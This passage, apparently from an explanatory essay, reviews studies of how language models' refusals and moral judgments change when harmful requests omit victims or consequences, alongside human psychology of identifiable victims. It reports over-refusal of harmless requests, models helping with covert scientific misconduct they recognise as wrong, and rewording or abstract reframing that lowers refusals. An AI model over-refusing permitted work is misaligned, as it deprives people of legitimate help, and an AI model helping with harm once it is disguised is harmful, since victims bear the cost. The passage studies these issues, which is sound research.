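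Schein and Gray also claim that people fill in a missing wrongdoer or victim, so leaving the victim out of a description may not make a wrong seem milder. After a terrible flood, people look for someone to blame, and when an act seems wrong, they perceive a victim even if nobody has mentioned one. Somebody who objects to the woman cutting up her flag may think of the soldiers who fought under it, or expect her to regret what she has done.

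One objection to the theory is that many people condemn the acts in the flag, dog and incest stories, although nobody in the stories gets hurt. Defenders of the theory reply that people who condemn them don't fully accept that the acts are harmless. Readers told that the siblings used contraception and kept their secret can still expect the relationship to damage them.

This reply makes the theory impossible to disprove if researchers assume that people see harm in every act they condemn. To support the theory, researchers need a measure of perceived harm that is separate from the judgment of wrongness, and some evidence that the perception of harm comes first. The theory's claim that people fill in a missing victim makes that evidence harder to find. If people perceive a victim because the act already seems wrong, then something other than a victim must have made it seem wrong, at least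 at the start. Schein and Gray can answer that perceptions of harm and wrongness strengthen each other, but a critic who thinks people also care about loyalty or purity for their own sake can accept that too.

The theory's prediction for an absent victim depends on what else the description leaves out. "Falsify the inspection records" mentions nobody who could get hurt, but it still sounds wrong, so the theory predicts that a reader will think of the workers. The expression *an* + *b*/*n* also leaves out the wrongdoer and the wrongful act, so nothing prompts a reader to think of Joan Pickett. The experiments on shocks and cheating can't test this second case, because every participant knew there was a victim, even if only as one of four people sharing a loss of 8 shekels.

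## Do language models refuse less when people and consequences are left out?

Unlike the people in the experiments on shocks and cheating, a language model may have no sign that a victim exists. Researchers have reduced refusals by rewriting harmful requests as abstract problems. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) note in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* that safety training often fails on unfamiliar or disguised inputs.

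Reframing a request changes many things at once, so safety evaluations that change one feature at a time are more useful here. Several have varied a request's wording, the consequences it mentions or the kind of person it would hurt. None removes the victim while keeping everything else the same.

### Alarming wording and real harm

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, argue that safety-trained models react to how a request sounds and reason poorly about the consequences of answering it, a problem they call "consequence-blindness". They test for it by separating a request's semantic risk (how alarming its wording and context are) from its outcome risk (how much real harm an answer could do). Each can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

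| | Answer could do real harm | Answer would be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming context | should refuse | should answer (refusing is over-refusal) |
| Mild context | should refuse (answering is unsafe) | should answer |

A model that relied on context alone would get the top right and bottom left cells wrong. Their benchmark, CB-Bench, has 600 requests in 150 groups of four, one for each cell. The groups cover 15 topics in biotechnology, finance, the internet, manufacturing and everyday techniques such as opening locks. GPT-4o drafted the requests, and the researchers filtered them by hand.

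Each request has a question and a sentence of background. In each group, two requests share a dangerous question and two share a harmless one, usually about law or ethics, so only the background differs within each pair. For example, one harmless question is when it is a crime to own lockpicking tools. The writer is a criminology student in the mild version and admits to practising on the neighbours' doors in the alarming one.

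In a "mild" background, therefore, the writer states an innocent purpose. The dangerous question is worded the same way in both backgrounds, so it is no more abstract in the mild one. Some of the alarming backgrounds mention people the writer means to harm and the mild ones don't, but the writer's purpose also changes, so the benchmark can't show whether a change in refusals comes from removing the victim or removing the stated bad intention.

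### What the 12 models did

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, with GPT-4o judging the answers. The first column of figures below counts only groups in which the model refused the dangerous question in its alarming context, and shows how often it then answered the same question in the mild one. The second counts only groups in which the model answered the harmless question in its mild context, and shows how often it refused in the alarming one. (The paper's appendix defines this second rate as the chance that the model accepts, but that must be a slip, because the results treat a lower rate as better.)

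| Model | Answered dangerous question, mild context | Refused harmless question, alarming context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 43% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B | 20% | 38% |
| *Reasoning models* | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68% | 9% |
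| QwQ-32B | 65% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 18% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17% | 46% |

Changing one background sentence removed between 17% and 84% of a model's refusals. Small differences between models mean little, though. In a sample of 100 answers, three human annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether the model had refused, and GPT-4o agreed with the humans 79% of the time.

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more consequence-blind than ordinary ones, mainly because they over-refuse. The two versions of Qwen3-30B support this conclusion, since the reasoning version refused far more harmless questions and answered dangerous ones about as often. But QwQ-32B and the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning) made the opposite error, answering 65% to 84% of the dangerous questions and refusing only 5% to 9% of the harmless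 ones. Averaged over the table, the reasoning models answered 55% of the dangerous questions and refused 23% of the harmless ones, while the other models answered 34% and refused 40%.

The table also only partly supports the broader claim that models neglect outcomes. If a model went only by the background sentence, both of its rates would be 100%, and if it went only by the harm an answer could do, both would be zero. In all 12 models the two rates add up to less than 100%, which means that dangerous questions in a mild context drew more refusals than harmless questions in an alarming one. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused 82% of the dangerous questions and 65% of the harmless ones. So the question itself seems to have mattered more than the background. However, Wu and colleagues' way of counting favours this result, because they leave out groups where the model answered even the openly malicious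 request. The full picture could be worse for the distilled models, which may have answered many of those requests.

### Refusals that follow the wording

Replacing individual words can also make a model less likely to refuse. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports this for harmful requests that five Qwen3.5 models had refused. Refusals fell by 8 to 20 percentage points on one set of requests and by 16 to 24 on another. Larger models were less affected on the first set but not on the second.

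On the first set, refusals fell, but the share of answers that a separate model judged harmful rose by at most 2.6 points. In the largest model, refusals fell by 7.6 points and harmful answers rose by 0.4 points. A model may answer instead of refusing and still provide nothing dangerous, so a fall in the refusal rate can overstate the increase in harm.

Wording also affects whether models refuse harmless requests. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested models on about 10,000 paraphrased prompts that they consider harmless, and found that models sometimes accepted one wording and refused a close equivalent. Llama 2 13B, an old model, refused 62% of the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 2%. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because the filter meant to exclude harmful prompts kept only those with middling risk scores, and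 the loose test for similar meaning let through some paraphrases that differed in meaning.

Newer models seem less likely to refuse safe requests just because they contain alarming words. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest, a set of safe requests that contain such words. They refused 15% to 45% of FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless requests. On three sets of harmful requests, they refused 60% to 98%.

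Those figures cover only refusals that the model wrote. Providers also run separate classifiers that can block a request, and these accounted for about half of all refusals by Anthropic's Opus 5. If a study doesn't separate the two, a refusal it records may have come from a classifier rather than from the model's own judgment.

### Reminding a model of the consequences

If models refuse less because a request hides its consequences, prompting them to think about consequences should restore some refusals. Wu and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The harmful requests came from the StrongREJECT benchmark, in plain form and rephrased to be more persuasive, and the harmless requests came from XSTest. Each model received the requests alone, with an instruction to evaluate their safety, or with an instruction to consider the real-world consequences of fulfilling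 them. The table shows the share of requests each model answered.

| Model and requests | No instruction | General safety | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harmful, plain | 35.3% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| Qwen, harmful, rephrased | 72.8% | 35.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen, harmless | 65.6% | 45.7% | 50.0% |
| Mistral, harmful, plain | 77.3% | 22.8% | 24.5% |
| Mistral, harmful, rephrased | 87.8% | 59.2% | 48.1% |
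| Mistral, harmless | 78.6% | 59.8% | 64.2% |

For Qwen and the rephrased requests, Wu and colleagues say that the consequence instruction improved defence by 22.9% over the safety instruction and reduced vulnerability by 62.9% overall. Both are relative reductions:

(35.0 − 27.0) / 35.0 = 22.9%

(72.8 − 27.0) / 72.8 = 62.9%

The instruction to think about consequences lowered Qwen's compliance by 45.8 percentage points, 8 more than the 37.8-point reduction from the general safety instruction. For Mistral, the difference between the two instructions was 11 points.

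That extra benefit appeared mainly against rephrased requests. Wu and colleagues also tried two attacks that add text to a request without redescribing it. Under these, Qwen complied slightly more often when given the consequence instruction than when given the safety one (61% against 58%, and 56% against 54%). This is some evidence that rephrasing works partly by drawing attention away from consequences. But the instruction supplied no missing facts, so it could help only where the model could work out the consequences itself. In the plant example, it would be like asking the consultant to think about who might get hurt without explaining that *b* stands for injuries.

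Both instructions made Qwen answer fewer harmless requests. It answered 66% with neither instruction, 50% with the consequence instruction and 46% with the safety instruction.

Wu and colleagues then tried to train the models to reason step by step about real-world harm, using CS-Chain-4k, a dataset of 4,000 requests paired with answers that contain this reasoning. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the same requests paired with either general safety reasoning or answers without reasoning.

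| Qwen2.5-7B on CB-Bench | Answered dangerous question, mild context | Refused harmless question, alarming context |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.6% | 26.0% |
| Answers without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% |
| General safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% |

Each of the three kinds of training made the model far more cautious. Reasoning about consequences improved the two rates by only 2.8 and 1.8 points more than general safety reasoning did. With 150 groups, 2.8 points is at most about four requests. The corresponding gains for Mistral were 4.6 and 1.6 points.

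According to the paper's abstract, the training reduces over-refusal. On CB-Bench this is true only in comparison with the other trained copies, since Qwen refused twice as many harmless questions after training as before, and Mistral three times as many. On XSTest, the share of harmless requests answered rose from 66% to 71% for Qwen after training but fell from 71% to 68% for Mistral.

### Recognising misconduct and helping anyway

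A request may leave out its victims because they are hard to name. When a scientist fabricates data, for example, the people harmed include readers who believe the result and researchers who build on it. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, tested eight models on 1,350 requests, made from 270 research scenarios in five versions each. Four versions are requests for help with misconduct, ranging from very open to very covert, and the fifth is a request for legitimate help in the same situation.

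The models refused 85% of the most open requests and only 33% of the most covert. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked them in a separate conversation whether fulfilling the most covert requests would be misconduct, they answered yes for 91%. They helped with about two-thirds of the covert requests they recognised as misconduct. Averaged over all the misconduct requests, the share of recognised requests that a model helped with ranged from 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 73% for GPT-4o.

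Asking about misconduct invites a suspicious answer, and the models also saw misconduct in about a quarter of the legitimate requests. A rough correction for such false alarms still leaves a recognition rate of about 88%, so the gap is real. It doesn't show that the models noticed the problem while they were helping, because the two answers come from different conversations. (Other work has looked inside models for signs of this.)

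Meguimtsop and Acuna then had another model rewrite some of the requests, changing one feature at a time.

| Change to the request | Requests | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the act is acceptable, not for help with it | 32 | 52% | 88% |
| States the facts that the output would hide | 32 | 49% | 65% |
| States the requester's personal motive | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| Gives the goal as a better document, not misleading others | 13 | 44% | 41% |

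The second row comes closest to putting consequences back. A request to shorten a methods section can sound like ordinary editing, but it sounds worse with the added detail that the shorter text will not mention the use of synthetic images. The increase was 16 points, with a 95% interval from 11 to 22. That interval is about as narrow as it would be if all 256 request-model pairs were independent, but every model received the same 32 requests, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The rewriting model also declined to edit 40 of the 200 requests chosen for it, which may have removed some of the worst requests.

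The largest increase is harder to interpret because the change gives the model a different task. A model that replies "no, that isn't acceptable" has answered the question, but the judges could still count this as declining to help with misconduct. The result fits the possibility that a model can condemn an act when asked about it and then help carry it out. Jordan also changed the task, turning 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, into requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of them every time.

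General instructions helped more here than in Wu and colleagues' test, with a smaller rise in refusals of legitimate requests. Telling the models to state whether a request would facilitate misconduct before responding raised refusals of misconduct requests from 58% to 87%, and listing principles of responsible research raised them to 86%. Refusals of legitimate requests rose from 2% to 6% with the first instruction and to 4% with the second. The effect varied widely between models. On the most covert requests, the first instruction raised DeepSeek-V3.2's refusals from 9% to 86%, but Llama 4 Maverick's only from 6% to 31%.

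### Changing the victim without removing one

Models refuse some kinds of harmful request much more often than others. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the non-compliance rate was 95% for requests about violent crimes and 47% for requests for specialised advice. A violent crime has an obvious victim, but the two categories also differ in how severe the harm is and how often the request has an innocent use, so the gap is weak evidence that an obvious victim makes models refuse more.

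Khorramrouz and Levy kept the harmful request the same and changed only the group it targeted. They combined 800 request templates, such as demands for demeaning stereotypes, with 41 groups defined by gender, religion, nationality or sexual orientation, and sent the resulting requests to three models from 2024. The models refused most often when requests targeted transgender people, Mexicans and Jews, and less often when they targeted men, Americans and Taoists. GPT-4o showed no reliable difference by gender. Refusals therefore depended on who the victims were, possibly because the models' safety training contained more examples of abuse against some groups than others. Every request had a target, so the study did not test whether models refuse less when victims are left out.

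The closest test of how the description of an individual victim affects refusals is *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, a preprint by Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026). They wrote 300 pairs of requests for messages that justify digital abuse, such as secretly tracking a woman's location. The requests in each pair were identical except that one described the victim as an intimate partner, for example "my wife", and the other as a stranger or slight acquaintance. ChatGPT 5.2 complied 4.4 times as often when the victim was a partner, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 10.8 times as often. The other four systems they tested complied with nearly every request, so the description made no visible difference.

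Those multiples come from a sample weighted toward scenarios where the models had already failed. In the balanced set of 1,600 requests per system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 9.4% of requests about a wife or live-in partner (30 of 320) and 0.3% of those about a stranger (1 of 320). ChatGPT 5.2 complied with 15.3% and 3.4%. If a closer victim always drew more protection, the models would have complied less often when the target was a partner. But "my wife" is close to the person making the request, whereas in Milgram's experiment the learner was close to the person deciding whether to go on. The request also looks different, because couples sometimes share their locations and strangers rarely do.

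Lyu and colleagues also varied how the victim responded. ChatGPT 5.2 complied with 20.5% of requests when she showed only silent discomfort and with 9.0% when she had taken defensive action, such as blocking the man or consulting a lawyer. If both percentages are out of the 400 requests at each level, the two levels in between account for only 24 of the 142 instances of compliance, so compliance did not fall steadily as her resistance grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 29 times when she showed only silent discomfort and once when she had taken defensive action.

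Stating the harm outright had a much larger effect. When Lyu and colleagues added a preamble saying that the request was being evaluated against a European Union directive on violence against women, and that content supporting such abuse would count as harmful, all six systems refused almost everything, including the four that had refused fewer than 1% of the same requests without it. The study had no harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the preamble made the systems better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just more likely to refuse any request.

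Stating who would benefit made no such difference. Jordan rewrote requests so that only the beneficiary changed, and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the versions that would help other people and 76.5% of the self-serving ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +7 points. An innocent purpose did lower refusals in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but it was compared with a malicious purpose, not a selfish one.

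Meguimtsop and Acuna came closest to measuring the effect of mentioning a victim. They recorded nine features of each request, including whether it named a specific party that the misconduct would harm, and their two human annotators agreed closely on this feature. But they discuss no effect for it, and it was not among the four features they changed in the rewriting experiment. They chose those four because each was consistently linked with refusal, which suggests that naming a victim was not. A good direct test would be to add a sentence about a patient or a colleague to their requests and change nothing else.

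## Do language models react to victims and distance as people do?

Researchers can also test whether models respond to victims by giving the models tasks that psychologists gave to people, such as dividing a few dollars or judging a dilemma. These tasks measure generosity and judgment instead of refusal, but they vary the victim more carefully than most studies of refusals do.

### A $5 donation

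Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, ran ten experiments on 16 models from nine developers and collected 51,955 usable answers. Most of the experiments follow the Save the Children studies, except that the $5 is imaginary and the model can donate only whole dollars. The letter is about either one child, such as Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, or food shortages affecting millions of people. Each letter has five versions.

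In the first experiment the models gave an average of $4.06 to the child and $3.79 to the statistical victims, a difference of d = 0.223. This is close to the published human average for single victims, which Lee and Feeley reported as a correlation of 0.10, equivalent to a d of about 0.20. Raiyan treats the 0.10 as a d and so calls the models' effect about twice the human one. The models' effect is larger than the near-zero human estimate that remained after correction for publication bias.

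The results behind the average vary greatly between models. The table gives results for nine of the models at two temperature settings. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at temperature 0 a model nearly always gives its most likely answer.

| Model | Gift to child | Gift to statistical victims | d | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
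| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 | – | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
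| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

Kimi K2.5 had the largest effect, but it gave only 35 usable answers, compared with 130 from most models. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.2 favoured the child at one temperature and the statistical victims at the other.

### Five answers, many times over

The results may be so unstable because most of the averages behind the last column seem to rest on effectively five answers, one for each version of a letter, rather than 50. An average of 50 answers could be any multiple of two cents, yet all 26 averages for the 13 models with complete data are multiples of 20 cents. That would be extremely unlikely unless each model gave the same answer all ten times it read a particular version.

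Claude Opus 4.6's apparent preference for statistical victims is very small. Its figures are exactly what we would see if it gave $2 for one version of the child's letter in each of three runs at temperature 0, and $3 every other time.

The evidence for the pooled effect is also much weaker than its published p value of 0.000002 suggests, because the calculation treats every repeated answer as separate evidence. The p value also seems to be based on about 1,855 answers, although the first experiment had 3,726. Raiyan's breakdown by temperature covers all 3,726 and gives d = 0.24 at temperature 0 and d = 0.10 at 0.7, or roughly 0.13 overall. Treating each model as one subject gives an average d of 0.37, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.79. The models as a group probably favour the described child, but we can't say by how much, and the figures for individual models are too uncertain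 to rank them. The paper is a single-author preprint, and peer review might have caught some of these problems.

### Does training increase the effect?

Raiyan argues that training after pretraining amplifies the preference for an identified victim. The best evidence is a pair of models that differ mainly in that training. The effect was 0.47 in LLaMA 3 70B Base, which has only been pretrained, and 1.38 in the version trained to follow instructions.

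In dollars the two models are much closer. The base model gave the child 86 cents more than the statistical victims, and the instruction-trained model gave 99 cents more. The difference in d comes mostly from the denominator, because the instruction-trained model gave the child $5 every time and its answers varied much less. The $5 limit may also have hidden a larger preference, since the model could not have given the child more. So the comparison doesn't show whether training increased the gap.

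The limit also kept the task from detecting any preference that Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller LLaMA 3 8B Instruct might have had, since both gave $5 to everybody. Leaving them out raises the pooled effect to 0.265. The base version of the smaller LLaMA often failed to answer in the required format, so that pair is useless for the comparison.

### Does reasoning reverse it?

Raiyan's claim that reasoning models reverse the identifiable-victim effect does not hold as a general rule. The two DeepSeek models fit it, since V3, an ordinary model, favoured the child and R1, a reasoning model, slightly favoured the statistical victims. But GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, and it had the second-largest effect in favour of the identified victim. Raiyan groups it with the instruction-trained models, while Wu and colleagues put its smaller version, GPT-OSS-20B, among the reasoning models.

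A separate experiment asked models to reason before answering, and varied what they should reason about.

| Instruction | Gift to child | Gift to statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings and daily lives | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

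Raiyan expected step-by-step reasoning to reduce the preference for the child, as deliberation seemed to do in people, but it nearly tripled the effect. The proposed explanation is that each sentence a model writes adds to the emotional tone of the one before. Raiyan acknowledges that nobody has checked this against the models' written reasoning. The models gave more to the child even though the instruction specifically asked them to consider how many people they could help and how to use charitable money most effectively.

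Only the utilitarian instruction removed the gap, mainly by raising gifts to statistical victims by 40 cents. In the Save the Children studies, by contrast, the lesson and the arithmetic closed the gap by reducing people's gifts to the girl. The model experiment also suggests that what a model reasons about matters more than whether it reasons. A model that works carefully through a cost function may never consider the people the function affects.

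### Arithmetic and lessons

Raiyan also repeated, with models, the experiment in which people did arithmetic or described their feelings before they read the letter. Models gave the child $3.35 after answering questions about feelings and $2.84 after arithmetic (d = 0.51). Their gifts to statistical victims hardly changed (d = 0.09). This looks very much like the human result.

As in the human study, no group skipped both tasks, but two of the other experiments included a plain version of the donation question. Models gave the child $2.94 in one and $3.00 in the other. Compared with those amounts, arithmetic lowered gifts by 10 to 16 cents and questions about feelings raised them by 35 to 41 cents. In the human data, arithmetic seemed to account for most of the difference between the groups.

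Comparing separate experiments is risky, because the gap between the child and the statistical victims was about 17 cents in those two experiments but 36 cents in the untaught half of a third experiment, where models were also asked whether they knew of the identifiable-victim effect. Still, there is little sign that solving unrelated sums makes models much less generous to a victim they then read about.

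The third experiment tested the lesson about the effect. The lesson left the models' gifts to the child unchanged and lowered their gifts to statistical victims by 18 cents, so the gap grew from 36 to 54 cents. This is nearly the reverse of the result in people, where the lesson cut gifts to the child, although Raiyan says it closely replicates that result. The models could already identify the effect, and did so correctly in 94.5% of their answers. Telling them that favouring an identified victim is irrational didn't remove the effect either (d = 0.27).

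### One child, eight children and children far away

Kogut and Ritov found that identifying details increased gifts to a single child but not to a group of eight. In Raiyan's version, a full description raised gifts to a single child from $3.33 to $3.60 and gifts to a group of eight from $3.13 to $3.59, so details helped the group at least as much as the individual. The fully described group still received no more than the fully described single child.

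Adding details did not always increase donations. Models gave 38 cents more to a child known only by age than to "a child" with no details. Adding sex, name and home town lowered the average to $3.27, the lowest of the six versions, and a full life story raised it again to $3.62. Small and Loewenstein asked whether it matters that a victim has already been chosen when nothing else about them is known. That remains untested in models, because even the version with no details is about one particular child.

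Gifts also fell as the number of victims rose, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. This resembles compassion fade in people. But the single child was identified as six-year-old Amara, while the millions were unnamed, so part of the drop may come from that difference rather than from the number of victims.

The experiment on distance compared a child in Appalachia in the United States, one in Moldova and one in Mali. The models gave the American child an average of $4.08 and the Malian child $3.80 (d = 0.30), while their gifts to statistical victims in those two places differed by only 8 cents. Majumder and colleagues similarly found that Americans offered less for Russian children than for American ones. But much of the models' difference came from GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to the American child and $2.76 to the Malian one. If the 16 models were weighted equally, it accounts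 for about two-fifths of the difference.

It's also unclear what "far" means for a model. A student in Gothenburg is far from Kiruna, but a language model has no home. If it gives more to the American child, it may be following the viewpoint of the person it assumes is the participant or reader.

In this experiment the gap between identified and statistical victims was large, with d of about 1 or more at every distance. The wording may have caused much of this gap, because the models were deciding how much to give towards "the medical treatment described below", and only the letters about a particular child described any treatment.

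### Dilemmas with a family member or a scream

Generosity is a poor stand-in for whether a model will take part in harm. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, come closer, because their 22 models had to choose between keeping and breaking a moral rule. In one scenario, for instance, the only way to save hostages is to kill the gang leader who is holding them. The researchers made small changes to 302 such dilemmas:

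- A consequentialist change stated the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing a greater loss of life.
- An emotional change described the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, for example with "terrified screams".
- A relational change replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as "your family".

They put each dilemma to each model 60 times, with different question formats and orders of the two options, and measured

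shift = P(break the rule | changed dilemma) − P(break the rule | original dilemma).

Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, and nearly all were toward breaking the rule. Models that followed the rules more strictly at first moved by about as much as the others. On average across the models, stating the consequences had the largest effect and changing the relationship the smallest.

A survey of 132 people found the reverse order. People moved by 12.2 points when the victims were close to them, 10.5 points when the description was emotional and 8.3 points when it stated the benefits. The survey used only 20 of the dilemmas, so the choice of dilemmas could explain part of the contrast. Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether models moved most on the same dilemmas as people. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero. Only 3 of the 18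 correlations they list for the best-matching model from each provider are that large.

Models, then, respond to vivid suffering and social distance in the same general direction as people. But the suffering in these dilemmas belongs to the people whom breaking the rule would save, whereas the victim of a harmful request is hurt when the model complies. If models favor whoever's suffering the text describes, describing the victim of a harmful request should make them refuse more often. The experiment didn't test this.

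### Harm in the argument

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to harm somebody for the greater good. The models gave ratings either alone or after copies of the same model had discussed the dilemma in pairs or threes. Discussion made every model more accepting of direct, personal harm, though the change in GPT-4.1 was reliable only in groups of three. Ratings of impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save several, did not change significantly.

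In one discussion, two copies of a model considered a parent who must choose which of two children an enemy doctor will experiment on, or lose both. The first copy began with a rating of 2. The ratings rose as the copies agreed with each other about coercion, empathy and "moral resilience" and moved away from discussing the experiments. The final ratings were 7 and 6.

The researchers then measured the arguments with automated tools. Arguments that focused more on harm tended to accompany lower acceptability ratings, with correlations of −0.19 for models judging alone and −0.16 for both pairs and groups of three. These correlations explain only about 3 or 4 percent of the variation in ratings. They also don't show that thinking about harm caused the harsher ratings, since a model already inclined to reject an act will probably write about the harm it does.

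Concreteness mattered even less. Its correlations with acceptability were 0.08, −0.03 and −0.04. The measure averaged the concreteness of individual words on a scale from 1 (such as "freedom") to 5 (such as "rock"). The arguments were all fairly abstract moral essays that scored between about 2.0 and 2.6, so there was little variation that could have affected the ratings. The result doesn't show what would happen if the dilemma itself became more concrete, as in the dilemmas Brustman and Horton rewrote for people.

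A smaller study did change the story while keeping the question the same. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked five models to rate the moral character of a student whose classmate either returned her iPad or broke it. All five rated her as more moral when the iPad was broken, by 0.5 to 1.9 points out of 9, compared with 0.5 in people. This is weak evidence, with only ten answers per condition, but it fits the dilemma results, in which mentioning suffering also changed what models said about the person who suffered. In a second story, three of the five models gave no usable rating when the woman had been sexually assaulted, even though the question was only about her character. This suggests that describing a victim vividly may sometimes lead a model to decline a harmless question.

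### Would models behave the same if the stakes were real?

All of these tasks are also hypothetical, which is another form of distance. No child receives the models' donations, and a model loses nothing by giving $5. In nine of the ten experiments, Raiyan also told the models to answer naturally, as a person would in a behavioral economics study, so their answers may be predictions of what such a person would do. This is more likely because most of the models could identify the effect being tested, and because one version of the letter closely follows the published original, including Rokia's name. Liu changed names and details in the published stories so that models would be less likely to recognize them.

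People also know when they are in a study, but the participants in the original Save the Children experiments were giving away money they could have kept. A model that takes a situation for a test might be less careful because nobody would get hurt, or more careful because somebody is checking. Finding out which would require two otherwise identical tasks, one that the model believes is real and one that it believes is a test. None of these experiments includes that comparison, and a model's answer about a hypothetical donation doesn't show what it believes about its situation.

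### Did models inherit these reactions from people?

Raiyan explains the results by arguing that if people write with more feeling about one sick child than about a famine, a model that learns to predict their writing should do the same. Raiyan adds that the training text is full of humanitarian stories and charity appeals. The base version of LLaMA 3 70B supports this explanation, since it preferred the child before any instruction training. GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios also support it, with a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) describe this finding in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* but dispute what it means.

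One difficulty is that text records what people say about victims, which may not match what they do. The best replication found no identifiable-victim effect in people's donations, but the psychology literature and fundraising advice have described the effect for decades. A model could have learned it from those descriptions, and so inherited a belief about human behaviour that may be wrong. The differences between models are also a problem for the argument. Developers train on much of the same public text, so an inherited reaction should appear in most models at similar strength. The unreliable results for individual models could explain some of the differences, though probably not all.

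Schröder and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a model generalises to text worded like its training data rather than to situations with a similar meaning. They tested this by changing a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 scenarios from the earlier comparison, so that the meaning changed a great deal. The table gives average moral ratings for eight of them, with negative numbers for acts that seemed wrong and positive numbers for acts that seemed good.

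| Original act → reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Closes an elevator on an elderly neighbor → on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Keeps his wife from leaving home → from leaving earth | −3.00 → −0.06 | −3.98 → −3.67 |
| Pays debts before buying things for themselves → food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
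| Takes in a sister's children because she is ill → too lenient | 3.40 → 1.90 | 3.89 → 3.77 |
| Declines a job on principle with a weapons maker → a maker of cancer treatments | 2.40 → 1.42 | 3.86 → 3.79 |
| Breaks a wounded fighter's hand for information → takes his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |
| Copies a classmate's exam answers → exam notes | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

The rewording changed people's ratings of these eight acts by an average of 2.2 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.5 points. Schröder and colleagues report notable gaps between people and models, even for Centaur, which was trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments.

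Some of the new sentences are so odd that a model might reasonably treat them as typing errors, and people disagreed about them. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model, and larger ones may interpret such sentences more accurately. In the last two rows, its ratings changed more than people's did. But these objections don't easily explain the fourth row, which is an ordinary sentence. The change introduces children who may go without food, yet GPT-4o-mini rated the act slightly higher than before.

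The scenario in the first row removes the victim but keeps nearly all the words. People stopped objecting, but GPT-4o-mini condemned the act almost as strongly as before. A puzzle framing removes the words but leaves somebody who could get hurt. A model whose judgments follow wording this closely would probably miss that person.

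## Why would an abstract framing lower refusals?

Meguimtsop and Acuna's models often helped with research fraud that they had condemned in a separate conversation. The models may have missed the harm while helping, or recognized it and helped anyway. At least four explanations are possible, and they predict different results if we put a victim back into a puzzle and change nothing else. In the plant example, we would add one sentence explaining that the *b* in the cost function comes from injuries.

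### Four explanations

The hidden-harm explanation is that the model doesn't represent the harm at all once the request no longer mentions the people and consequences. A model can minimise a function without working out what its constants stand for. This explanation is strongest for requests like the bare cost function, where even a careful reader would see little sign of harm. It predicts that the extra sentence will bring refusals back to roughly the rate for the plain request.

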